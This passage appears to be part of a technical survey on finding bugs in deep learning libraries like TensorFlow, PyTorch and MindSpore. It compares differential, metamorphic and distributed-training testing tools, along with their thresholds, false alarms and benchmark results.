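Abandoned libraries can still be useful for comparison, as Theano and CNTK were in exposing TensorFlow's bugs. But they become less useful over time because they lack newer functions and become harder to install alongside current software.

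### Keras 3 makes backend comparison easier again

Keras 2 stopped supporting several backends after version 2.3.1, so testers also lost the front end that had made it easy to compare libraries. Gu and colleagues used that version, but it did not support TensorFlow releases newer than 2.0.0, so they had to check by hand whether the bugs were still present in a later release.

Later researchers often used conversion programs instead, but these can fail. Mu and colleagues tried to convert altered copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 to run on four libraries. None of the conversions to TensorFlow worked, so they could show results only for MindSpore, PyTorch and ONNX.

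Keras 3 again supports multiple backends, now with newer libraries. *Migrating Keras 2 code to multi-backend Keras 3* (Sreepathihalli, 2023) describes the older code as "TensorFlow-only" and explains how to convert it. According to Keras, the same program can now run on TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. A fourth backend, OpenVINO, can run trained models but not train them.

A tool like Muffin could therefore again compare losses and gradients across three libraries and use a majority vote to identify the library that probably has the bug. All three are under active development, so the results would be more relevant to current users than Muffin's were.

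Researchers seem to have made little use so far of Keras 3's ability to run on multiple backends. Duan and colleagues included Keras 3.14.1 in XAMT but ran it only on TensorFlow. DevMuT compares PyTorch and JAX with MindSpore, which is not a Keras 3 backend.

A disagreement between backends in Keras 3 could come from the code that connects Keras to a backend, rather than from a bug in TensorFlow, JAX or PyTorch. Several of the bugs CRADLE found were in this kind of code. Keras's developers appear willing to fix their own mistakes, since they confirmed and fixed all seven of XAMT's reports about Keras.

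### How many known bugs function-level tools find

Testing a tool on known bugs gives a better idea of what it misses than counting the bugs it finds. A tool that finds 50 bugs looks good whether the library contains 60 or 6,000. Zhang and colleagues identify the lack of common benchmarks as a problem for the whole field.

*Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (Shiri Harzevili, Pham and Wang, 2023) built a benchmark from 627 bugs reported between 2020 and 2022, 393 in PyTorch and 234 in TensorFlow. It tested three function-level tools: FreeFuzz, DeepREL and DocTer, which works out a function's permitted arguments from its documentation. Only 257 of the bugs were in functions that at least one of the tools could test.

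For each bug, the researchers installed a version of the library that contained it and ran up to 500 tests per function. They then compared the tools' error messages with the original bug reports.

| Tool | PyTorch bugs found | TensorFlow bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 8 of 176 (4.5%) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) |
| DeepREL | 7 of 176 (4.0%) | 1 of 43 (2.3%) |
| DocTer | 1 of 134 (0.7%) | 3 of 41 (7.3%) |

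Shiri Harzevili and colleagues conclude that the tools found 22 of the 257 bugs (8.6%). The 22 is the sum of the six counts in the table, so a bug found by two tools would be counted twice.

Some details of the experiment may have made the tools look worse than they are. DeepREL produced no tests for PyTorch 1.11, which contained 50 of the 176 bugs. Excluding that version, it found 7 of 126 bugs, or 5.6%. Matching error messages also works poorly for bugs that return a wrong number without raising an error. The limit of 500 tests was low for a function-level tool, given that FlashFuzz can run many thousands of tests on one function.

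### Why the tools missed them

The study classifies the reasons for the misses. It counts DocTer separately from FreeFuzz and DeepREL, so one bug can appear twice.

| Reason | Misses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The tool could have generated the right input but did not | 119 | 32% |
| The tool did not recognise an inconsistent result | 72 | 20% |
| The bug needed an extreme or unusual input | 46 | 13% |
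| The bug needed a chain of function calls | 40 | 11% |
| The bug needed a particular context | 35 | 10% |
| The tool did not measure time or memory | 26 | 7% |
| Other reasons | 29 | 8% |

About a fifth of the missed bugs involved a chain of calls or a particular context, which single-function tests do not provide. This is some of the best evidence that these tests miss real bugs of this kind, because the bugs came from users and security researchers rather than from a tool designed to find them.

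Generating models would not necessarily supply the context that a layer's unit tests lack. PyTorch's padding function, for example, failed when its fill value was "False" instead of 0, but only inside a module that PyTorch's compiler was processing. That module did nothing except pad its input, so a tester would need the compiler but no other layers to trigger the failure.

The one-fifth figure could also be too low for libraries in general. Of the 234 TensorFlow bugs, 179 came from security advisories. The researchers looked for bugs that an attacker could trigger by passing a malicious input to a function, and such bugs often need only one call. They also excluded bugs that did not involve a function in the libraries' Python interface.

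Many of the other misses were simpler to remedy. FreeFuzz and DeepREL never chose special integer values above 1,024, so they missed bugs that only much larger values trigger. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues wrote a small add-on that supplies boundary values and special types of data. It helped FreeFuzz find 12 more bugs, DeepREL 12 and DocTer 14, more than doubling each tool's total without building any models.

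The experiment shows that function-level tools miss most known bugs. It did not include whole-model tools such as CRADLE, LEMON or Muffin, so it does not show that they would find more. Compiler-testing tools, which do build models, also missed about two thirds of the bugs in the benchmark of silent errors in PyTorch's compiler.

### What users and developers report

Mu and colleagues looked at past bugs more broadly. They collected problem reports about PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore up to the end of 2023 and sampled 1,000 high-priority reports for each library. Six volunteers sorted them by symptom:

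| Symptom | Share of reports | What a test would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 25.7% | Whether the program finishes |
| Faulty, missing or conflicting functions | 17.4% | Varies |
| Problems with memory, processors or stuck processes | 15.6% | Use of the computer's resources |
| Installation and deployment failures | 11.7% | Installation on different systems |
| Wrong or inconsistent results | 10.0% | Outputs |
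| Slow execution | 9.4% | Running time |
| Abnormal loss or poor accuracy | 6.7% | Results of training or prediction |
| Wrong or missing documentation | 3.6% | The documentation |

About 15% of the reports concern mistakes in the documentation or failures to install a library, which running the same model on two libraries cannot reveal. Another 25% concern problems with resources or speed, which a tool can detect only if it measures resources and speed, as DevMuT does. Wrong and inconsistent results, the main target of tools like CRADLE, make up only 10%.

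That 10% may understate how common wrong results are, because users notice a crash immediately but may never notice a slightly wrong gradient. The gradient accumulation bug in Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example, remained for years after a user first saw its effects. Comparing libraries is most useful for finding bugs like this, which users are the least likely to report.

The classification has other limits. The number of operators needed to trigger a bug cannot be determined from its symptoms, since a crash during training may come from a single function. The definition of high priority also varied. For TensorFlow, the researchers used every report labeled as a bug, after checking 1,500 of them and judging that developers treated over 90% as high priority.

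Mu and colleagues also identified 34 high-priority bugs among those found by CRADLE, LEMON, AUDEE and COMET. Of these, 13 were mistakes in how a function handled its settings and 15 were NaN, wrong or inconsistent results. The 34 bugs covered eight of the study's 21 detailed categories. The largest gap was in problems with training performance, which none of the four tools could detect.

Comparing two libraries may miss bugs that both have. Guan and colleagues examined 1,452 reports about PyTorch and TensorFlow from the second half of 2024 and found 74 pairs that described similar problems in the two libraries. In one pair, a convolution with 65,537 output channels gave different results on a CPU and a GPU in both libraries. A tester who compared only the two libraries' GPU results might see no disagreement.

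### Testing while a library is under development

Most of the studies ran their tools on finished releases, but running them continually during development could catch bugs before they reach users. *CEDAR* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 20 versions of PyTorch and TensorFlow. It combined DocTer with EAGLE, a tool that runs equivalent sets of operations in the same library and compares the results.

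CEDAR found 83 bugs in 140 functions. Sixty of them were already known, and the researchers estimated that continuous testing would have found these bugs 338.6 days earlier on average. Developers confirmed or fixed 21 of the 23 new bugs.

The time and storage needed for testing are a major obstacle because thousands of lines in these libraries change every day. Xie and colleagues reduced the running time by a factor of 15.4 and the storage by a factor of 9.7. Their results are a good reason to test frequently, but not to prefer whole models, since DocTer and EAGLE need neither a second library nor a complete neural network.

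DevMuT provides more direct evidence that library developers find generated models useful. The MindSpore community has used it for continuous quality checks since December 2023. This is a stronger endorsement than a confirmed bug report, because the community has chosen to keep running the tool and dealing with its false alarms. However, MindSpore is only one library, and part of DevMuT's appeal comes from its checks on memory and training, which earlier model-level tools lacked.

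### A compiler bug that reached users

Surrounding operations can also matter in production. In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about problems that had made its Claude models give worse answers. One was a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. It affected a fast, approximate method of selecting the most likely next pieces of text.

The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which operations ran before and after it and on whether debugging tools were on. A test of the operation alone could therefore have passed while the full model failed.

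The engineers reproduced the underlying bug in a small program, which gave the correct result on a CPU. Comparing CPU and TPU results could have exposed the bug if the test had used a configuration that triggered it. Anthropic's routine evaluations had not detected the drop in quality that users were reporting.

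## When disagreement is not a bug and agreement is not correctness

Comparing two results exposes a bug only if they ought to match and the mistake affects just one of them. Rounding, random layers and unclear specifications can make correct libraries disagree, which wastes testers' time. If both libraries share a mistake, their results can match and the bug goes unnoticed. Several tools reduce these problems by changing what they compare, but each relies on a new assumption.

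### How rounding differences grow and vanish

Gu and colleagues report that the outputs of a layer often differ by less than 10⁻⁶ between libraries, and that later layers can enlarge or shrink these differences. Suppose a layer returns 1.000000 on library A and 1.000001 on library B. What happens next depends on the following operation:

| Next operation | Library A | Library B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
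| Max pooling, with a neighbouring value of 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 0.7310586 | 0.7310588 | 0.0000002 |
| Multiplication by a weight of 100 | 100.0000 | 100.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Thresholded ReLU with a limit of 1 | 0 | 1.000001 | 1.000001 |

Thresholded ReLU keeps values above its limit and sets the rest to zero. Both libraries apply it correctly here, but Muffin would still flag the layer because the difference between their values jumps from below 0.00001 to above 0.15. Raising Muffin's 0.15 threshold to 0.5 would not prevent this false alarm.

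More often, a difference grows gradually. If every layer multiplies it by 1.5, a difference of 0.000001 becomes 0.00006 after 10 layers, 0.003 after 20 and 0.19 after 30. A threshold of 0.2 would avoid a false alarm in the 30-layer model, but in the 10-layer model it would hide a real error of 0.1. A threshold of 0.001 would suit the 10-layer model but raise false alarms in the other two.

The order of operations can also change a result by far more than its last few digits. *Differential Testing of Cross Deep Learning Framework APIs* (Deng, Meng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a library that computes a × b / N on a CPU and a / N × b on a GPU. If all three numbers are 10²⁰, the CPU version returns infinity because a × b is 10⁴⁰, which is too large for float32, while the GPU version returns 10²⁰. Both formulas are mathematically correct, though a careful programmer might prefer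 the second.

### Choosing a threshold

The tools differ widely in how much disagreement they allow. The misplaced constant in CNTK's batch normalization changed an output of about 1 by 0.0005 when the variance was 1. TensorScope (Deng and colleagues) usually allows a difference of 0.0001, so it would flag this error. *D3* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) allows about 0.0006 for an output of that size, and *EAGLE* (Wang, Lutellier and colleagues, 2022) allows about 0.01, so both would miss it.

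A tight threshold can flag differences that are within the precision of the calculation. In one of TensorScope's tests, TensorFlow calculated the logarithm of a softmax with 16-bit numbers. A conversion program then translated the model for PyTorch and changed the calculation to 64-bit numbers. Nine of the ten outputs differed by more than the threshold, the largest by 0.039. But 16-bit numbers the size of these outputs are 0.0625 apart, so the two results differed by less than one step.

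Deng and colleagues trace this disagreement to the converter. The disagreement is a real problem for someone who needs the converted model to behave exactly like the original, but a false alarm for someone checking whether either library calculates the function correctly. The "inconsistent" PyTorch result is probably more accurate.

One remedy is to give each model its own threshold. Mu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) do this in ModelMeta, the tool they present in *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing*. They ran the original models, examined typical results and set a separate threshold for each model and type of bug. This fits the thresholds to the models in the experiment, but a tester who adds a new model has to repeat the work.

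### Random layers

Dropout makes a direct comparison almost meaningless during training. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the layer sets each value to zero with probability 0.5 and doubles the rest, so an input of 1 becomes either 0 or 2. Two independent runs have a 50% chance of agreeing on one such value, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on ten. A single mismatch produces a difference of 2, far above any sensible threshold.

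Muffin skips layers that use randomness, so it cannot find bugs in them. EAGLE and D3 instead give both runs the same random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. This works best within one library, because different libraries may generate different choices from the same seed.

Even a fixed seed does not remove all randomness. For example, when several processes load the training data, it may arrive in a different order each time. D3 limits the effect by training for only one step, so it will miss failures that take many steps to develop, such as the MindSpore loss that eventually became minus infinity.

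### When the specification does not settle the answer

Categorical hinge, a loss function for classifiers, shows how libraries can disagree because nobody has specified the right behaviour. It penalizes a model unless the correct label scores at least 1 more than every wrong label:

loss = max(0, 1 + highest wrong score − correct score).

Suppose the correct label scores 0.2 and two wrong labels both score 0.5. Every library returns a loss of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. But the two wrong labels tie for the highest score, and the formula does not say how to divide the gradient between them. The libraries then follow the different rules for ties that Gu and colleagues found in their maximum functions:

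| Score | Gradient in TensorFlow | Gradient in Theano and CNTK |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong label, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wrong label, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

TensorFlow has the better answer here, even though a majority vote would mark it as wrong. Raising both wrong scores by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.001. TensorFlow's gradients predict this rise (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.001), whereas the other two libraries' gradients predict a rise of 0.002. In the max-pooling tie, by contrast, the vote correctly singled out Theano.

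Gu and colleagues ask library developers to pay more attention to such gaps. They suggest that the gaps could make adversarial inputs easier to construct, but they did not test this. A written rule for ties would help more than a better comparison tool, because developers could then check each library against the rule with an ordinary unit test.

### Why agreement can hide a bug

Comparing two versions of the same code can miss a mistake that both contain. TensorFlow has a function that checks whether a list of numbers never decreases. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Enhancing Differential Testing With LLMs For Testing Deep Learning Libraries* that it returned "true" for the list 10, 9 when the numbers were unsigned 32-bit integers, a type that cannot represent negative numbers.

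The function subtracted each number from the next and checked that no difference was negative. With unsigned integers, 9 − 10 wraps around to 4,294,967,295, so the check passed. The CPU version, the GPU version and an older TensorFlow function with the same purpose all gave the same wrong answer, so comparing them would not have revealed the bug. XAMT's replays on two processors had the same weakness.

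Comparing different libraries is safer, but the libraries are not always independent. PyTorch and TensorFlow can both use cuDNN on Nvidia chips, so a bug in cuDNN could affect both. Many functions also exist in only one library, and EAGLE estimates that a comparison between libraries would have missed 15 of the 25 bugs it reports for this reason.

Later layers can hide a disagreement. Suppose a max-pooling window contains 5 and 2 in one library and, because of a bug, 5 and 4 in another. Both return 5, so the outputs of every later layer match, and a tool that compares only final outputs would miss the bug. Muffin solves this problem by comparing the output of every layer, but this requires access to intermediate results, which a compiler that merges several layers into one calculation may not produce.

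Majority voting cannot identify a wrong result when no result has a majority. Gu and colleagues describe models that crashed one library and produced different results on the other two, and say that such cases take a lot of human effort to resolve. For the earlier patch with the values 6 and 8 and two padding zeros, if one library returns an average of 7, another returns 3.5 and the third crashes, voting cannot show which average is wrong.

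A metamorphic test could show which library is wrong. Adding 1 to both real values should raise their average by 1. The library that returned 7 now returns 8. The library that includes the padding returns (7 + 9 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 4, a rise of only 0.5, so it has the bug. This test needs no second library, but someone has to think of a relation that the faulty code breaks.

### EAGLE's equivalent calculations in one library

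EAGLE applies this idea systematically to pairs of equivalent calculations. Its 16 rules for creating such pairs draw on the libraries' documentation and on 35 relevant bugs among 1,542 reported problems. For example, a function should give the same result before and after compilation, and a trained model should behave the same after a user saves and reloads it.

Another rule concerns sparse arrays, which save memory by storing only the entries that are not zero. PyTorch has one function that multiplies two ordinary matrices and adds a third, and another that does the same for sparse matrices. In one test, the correct calculation was:

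- **Row 1:** −0.8196 + 0.1659 + 0.2454 = −0.4083
- **Row 2:** −1.4280 − 0.3607 − 0.9095 = −2.6982

The ordinary function returned these values, but the sparse one returned −0.7689 and −2.3375. It had added −0.3607 to the first row instead of the second because its code wrongly assumed that PyTorch stored an array row by row. TensorFlow has no direct counterpart of either function, so comparing the two libraries would have been difficult.

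The rules covered 1,427 functions in TensorFlow and PyTorch and produced 6,861 pairs of calculations. EAGLE tested each pair on up to 400 inputs and found 1,212 inconsistencies, which the researchers traced to 25 bugs. Thirteen were new, and developers confirmed or fixed nine of those. Comparing compiled and uncompiled functions revealed ten of the 25 bugs, and comparing ordinary and sparse arrays revealed seven.

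Finding most of these bugs required the comparison. EAGLE took its inputs from an existing function-level fuzzer, which found only five of the 25 on its own. Whole models mattered much less. Only two of the 16 rules used trained models, and those rules led to two bugs.

EAGLE assumes that the two calculations are equivalent and do not share a mistake. Six of its rules, which rebuild one function from others, found no bugs. The researchers suggest that developers already use some of these checks. For instance, TensorFlow's tests recalculate batch normalization from the formula in its documentation.

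The method is also slow. At the reported average of 33 minutes per pair for TensorFlow and 26 for PyTorch, the full set takes about 3,650 hours to run, or around six days with 24 pairs running at once.

### D3's comparison of distributed and ordinary training

Large models often need too much memory or time to train on one processor, so developers divide the data or the model among several. D3 checks that dividing them does not change the result. It trains the same generated model on the same data under many settings, varying the number of processors, the type of chip, the number format and how the model is divided. It then compares the outputs with those from ordinary training.

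One bug affected recommendation models in production at a multinational company. Suppose two GPUs each process half of the data and calculate average gradients of 4 and 6. The average for all the data is 5, but the company's models would have used the sum, 10. The error grew with the number of GPUs. If the company trained a new model on 128 GPUs and later updated it on 64, for example, the combined gradient fell by half. This changed the size of each training step and made the models less accurate.

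This would be hard to notice without a comparison, because the damage appears only after long training. A test of one layer on one processor could not reveal it either, since there would be only one gradient and no others to add to it.

For each library, D3 generated 400 models with ten inputs each. It ran them under 77 settings in PyTorch and 24 in TensorFlow. This produced 16,073 inconsistencies, which Wang and colleagues traced to 14 bugs. They also found seven crashes, bringing the total to 21 bugs. Twelve were new, and developers had confirmed or fixed 14 of the 21.

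Wang and colleagues conclude that 17 of the 21 bugs require a model with several layers and 11 require at least one training step. This is useful evidence for testing whole models, but it comes from a qualitative analysis of each bug rather than an experiment that tried to reproduce the bugs with single layers. They also judge that 20 of the 21 depend on the distributed settings or on the comparison with ordinary training. Adding those settings and that comparison to a simpler tool might therefore matter as much as generating larger models.

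D3 assumes that distributed and ordinary training should give the same result, but developers do not always intend this. Batch normalization is the clearest example. Suppose a batch contains the values 0, 2, 10 and 12. On one GPU the mean is 6, so 2 is below average and is normalized to about −0.78. If the batch is split evenly across two GPUs and one gets 0 and 2, the mean on that GPU is 1, so 2 is above average and is normalized to about 1.

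Wang and colleagues count this as a bug in both libraries, and it accounts for 1,362 of the inconsistencies. Both libraries also offer a version of the layer that shares the mean and variance between processors. The ordinary version is faulty only if users are entitled to expect it to do the same.

Wang and colleagues also state that all 16,073 inconsistencies reflect real bugs. But 7,003 of them belong to five reports that developers had not confirmed, so the share that reflects real bugs could be lower.

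### ModelMeta's branches that should change nothing

ModelMeta applies metamorphic testing to whole models. It adds a branch of new layers to an existing model and multiplies the branch's output by zero. The branch runs, but the model's output should stay the same.

A compiler could easily remove a constant zero, so ModelMeta calculates the zero from the model's own values. One of its four methods uses the fact that a square is never negative. If two layers return 3 and −1, ModelMeta

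1. adds them and squares the sum, which gives 4,
2. changes the sign, which gives −4,
3. applies ReLU, which gives 0,
4. multiplies the new branch's output, say 250, by this 0, and
5. adds the result to the original layer's output, which should not change.

Two other methods get a zero from inequalities between absolute values, such as |a| + |b| ≥ |a + b|. The last method gets it by adding a number to its negative. In one MindSpore model, the output changed even though the added branch should have contributed nothing. Developers attributed the error to the limited precision of the library's multiplication function.

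The design assumes that the new branch always returns finite numbers, since zero times infinity is NaN. Multiplying by zero also hides errors such as the branch returning 300 instead of 250, so the branch is better at exposing crashes, NaN and interference between layers than wrong but finite values in the layers it adds. ModelMeta partly compensates by also changing the settings and inputs of individual layers in ways that should not affect their results.

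Mu and colleagues started with 17 models for ten tasks and tested PyTorch, MindSpore and ONNX, a common format for exchanging models. They found 31 bugs: 14 crashes, ten wrong or abnormal results, five problems with memory or GPU use, and two cases of slow execution. Developers confirmed 27 and fixed 11.

They also ran other tools on the same libraries. One of these, Meta, checks metamorphic relations for ten individual functions.

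| Tool | Reports | False alarms | Confirmed bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelMeta | 43 | 12 (28%) | 27 |
| COMET | 15 | 6 (40%) | 5 |
| EAGLE | 22 | 8 (36%) | 4 |
| Meta | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 |
| Muffin | 0 | – | 0 |

ModelMeta's lead is too large to come only from its memory and speed checks, which account for six of the 27 confirmed bugs. But the comparison also favours it in other ways. Mu and colleagues tuned its thresholds to these models, while the other tools ran with default settings. Each tool ran for 100 rounds rather than for the same length of time, and ModelMeta took 17.1 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 for COMET and 2.6 for EAGLE.

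The table also shows how much false-alarm rates depend on the experiment. EAGLE's own study reports one false alarm among 26 inconsistent functions. In the table, where the libraries were partly different and other people judged the reports, more than a third were false alarms. ModelMeta's false alarms included four crashes caused by an incorrectly installed test environment, which no change to the comparison method would have prevented.

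### TensorScope and DLLens find counterparts in other libraries

Tests that compare two calculations within one library can still miss a mistake that both share. TensorScope and DLLens return to comparing different libraries, but they look for counterparts beyond the standard layers that a front end such as Keras provides.

TensorScope gets them from programs that convert models between libraries. To translate a model, a converter needs a rule for replacing each function with one or more functions in the other library. One rule replaces TensorFlow's function for adjusting the contrast of an image with the formula

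mean + contrast × (pixel − mean).

Given pixels of 2, 4 and 6 and a contrast of 1.5, two libraries' versions of a contrast function should both return 1, 4 and 7. TensorScope extracts rules for when two versions should agree from eight converters, then runs both versions on the same inputs. It also compares which inputs each library accepts. Inputs that both accept are likely to reach deeper code, and inputs that only one accepts may expose a difference in which inputs the libraries treat as valid.

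The tool covered 1,658 functions in six libraries and found 257 bugs, 230 of them new. Most (177) were crashes. Of the other 80, about 46 were precision problems, 27 were errors with special values and seven were errors in how libraries arrange data. Deng and colleagues also exploited such problems during conversion to reduce the accuracy of three models by 2.3% to 3.5%, showing that the problems can matter in practice.

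TensorScope assumes that the converter's rule is right. If the rule is wrong, a disagreement may point to a bug in the converter even though both libraries are correct, as in the log-softmax example. TensorScope's coverage also depends on what converters support. Deng and colleagues report that it covers half of TensorFlow's 1,028 operators. Li and colleagues count TensorFlow's functions more broadly and find converter-based counterparts for only 304 of 3,249.

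DLLens, the tool by Li and colleagues, uses a language model to write the missing counterparts. For TensorFlow's faulty check on decreasing numbers, the model combined three PyTorch functions to sort the list and test whether sorting changed it. Sorting 10, 9 gives 9, 10, so the PyTorch version correctly returned "false" and exposed the bug.

DLLens found counterparts for 1,401 TensorFlow and PyTorch functions, compared with 762 from converters. About 70% of the functions in the two libraries still have no known counterpart. The tool found 71 bugs, of which developers confirmed 59, including 46 that were previously unknown. On a random sample of 200 functions, it found at least 1.88 times as many bugs as earlier tools in the same time. Part of this advantage may come from also using the language model to work out which inputs will reach different parts of the code.

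The new assumption is that the language model's version is correct. DLLens runs checks to reject bad versions, but a version can pass on some inputs and fail on others, as the PyTorch version of the decreasing-numbers check does. If the input has two rows, 1, 2 and 0, 3, TensorFlow reads them as one sequence and should return "false", because 2 is followed by 0. The PyTorch version sorts each row separately, finds nothing to change and returns "true". A tester would then have to work out that the PyTorch version, rather than TensorFlow, was wrong.

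### Which tests can detect which faults

In this table, a single-layer test checks one layer against a known answer or rule. The last column covers comparisons such as those in EAGLE, D3 and ModelMeta.

| Type of fault | Single-layer test | Same model on several libraries | Comparison within one library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output from one layer | Yes, with the right input and settings | Yes, unless later layers hide it | Yes, if one calculation avoids the faulty code |
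| Correct output but wrong gradient | Yes, if it checks gradients on the right input | Yes, if the tool compares gradients | Yes, if it compares gradients and one calculation is correct |
| Same mistake in every library | Yes | No | Yes, if one calculation avoids the mistake |
| Fault in a function that only one library has | Yes | No, unless someone writes a counterpart | Yes |
| Fault that needs several connected operators | No | Yes, if the model contains the combination | Yes, if the test contains the combination |
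| Mistake in combining results from several processors | No | Only if both libraries support the same arrangement | Yes, by comparison with ordinary training |
| Crash or unexpected NaN | Yes, if one layer can trigger it | Yes | Yes |
| Excessive memory use or slow execution | Only if the test measures it and one layer can trigger it | Only if the tool measures it | Only if the tool measures it |
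| Different choices where the specification is unclear | No, until someone writes a rule | Finds the difference but cannot say who is right | Only if the library is inconsistent with itself |
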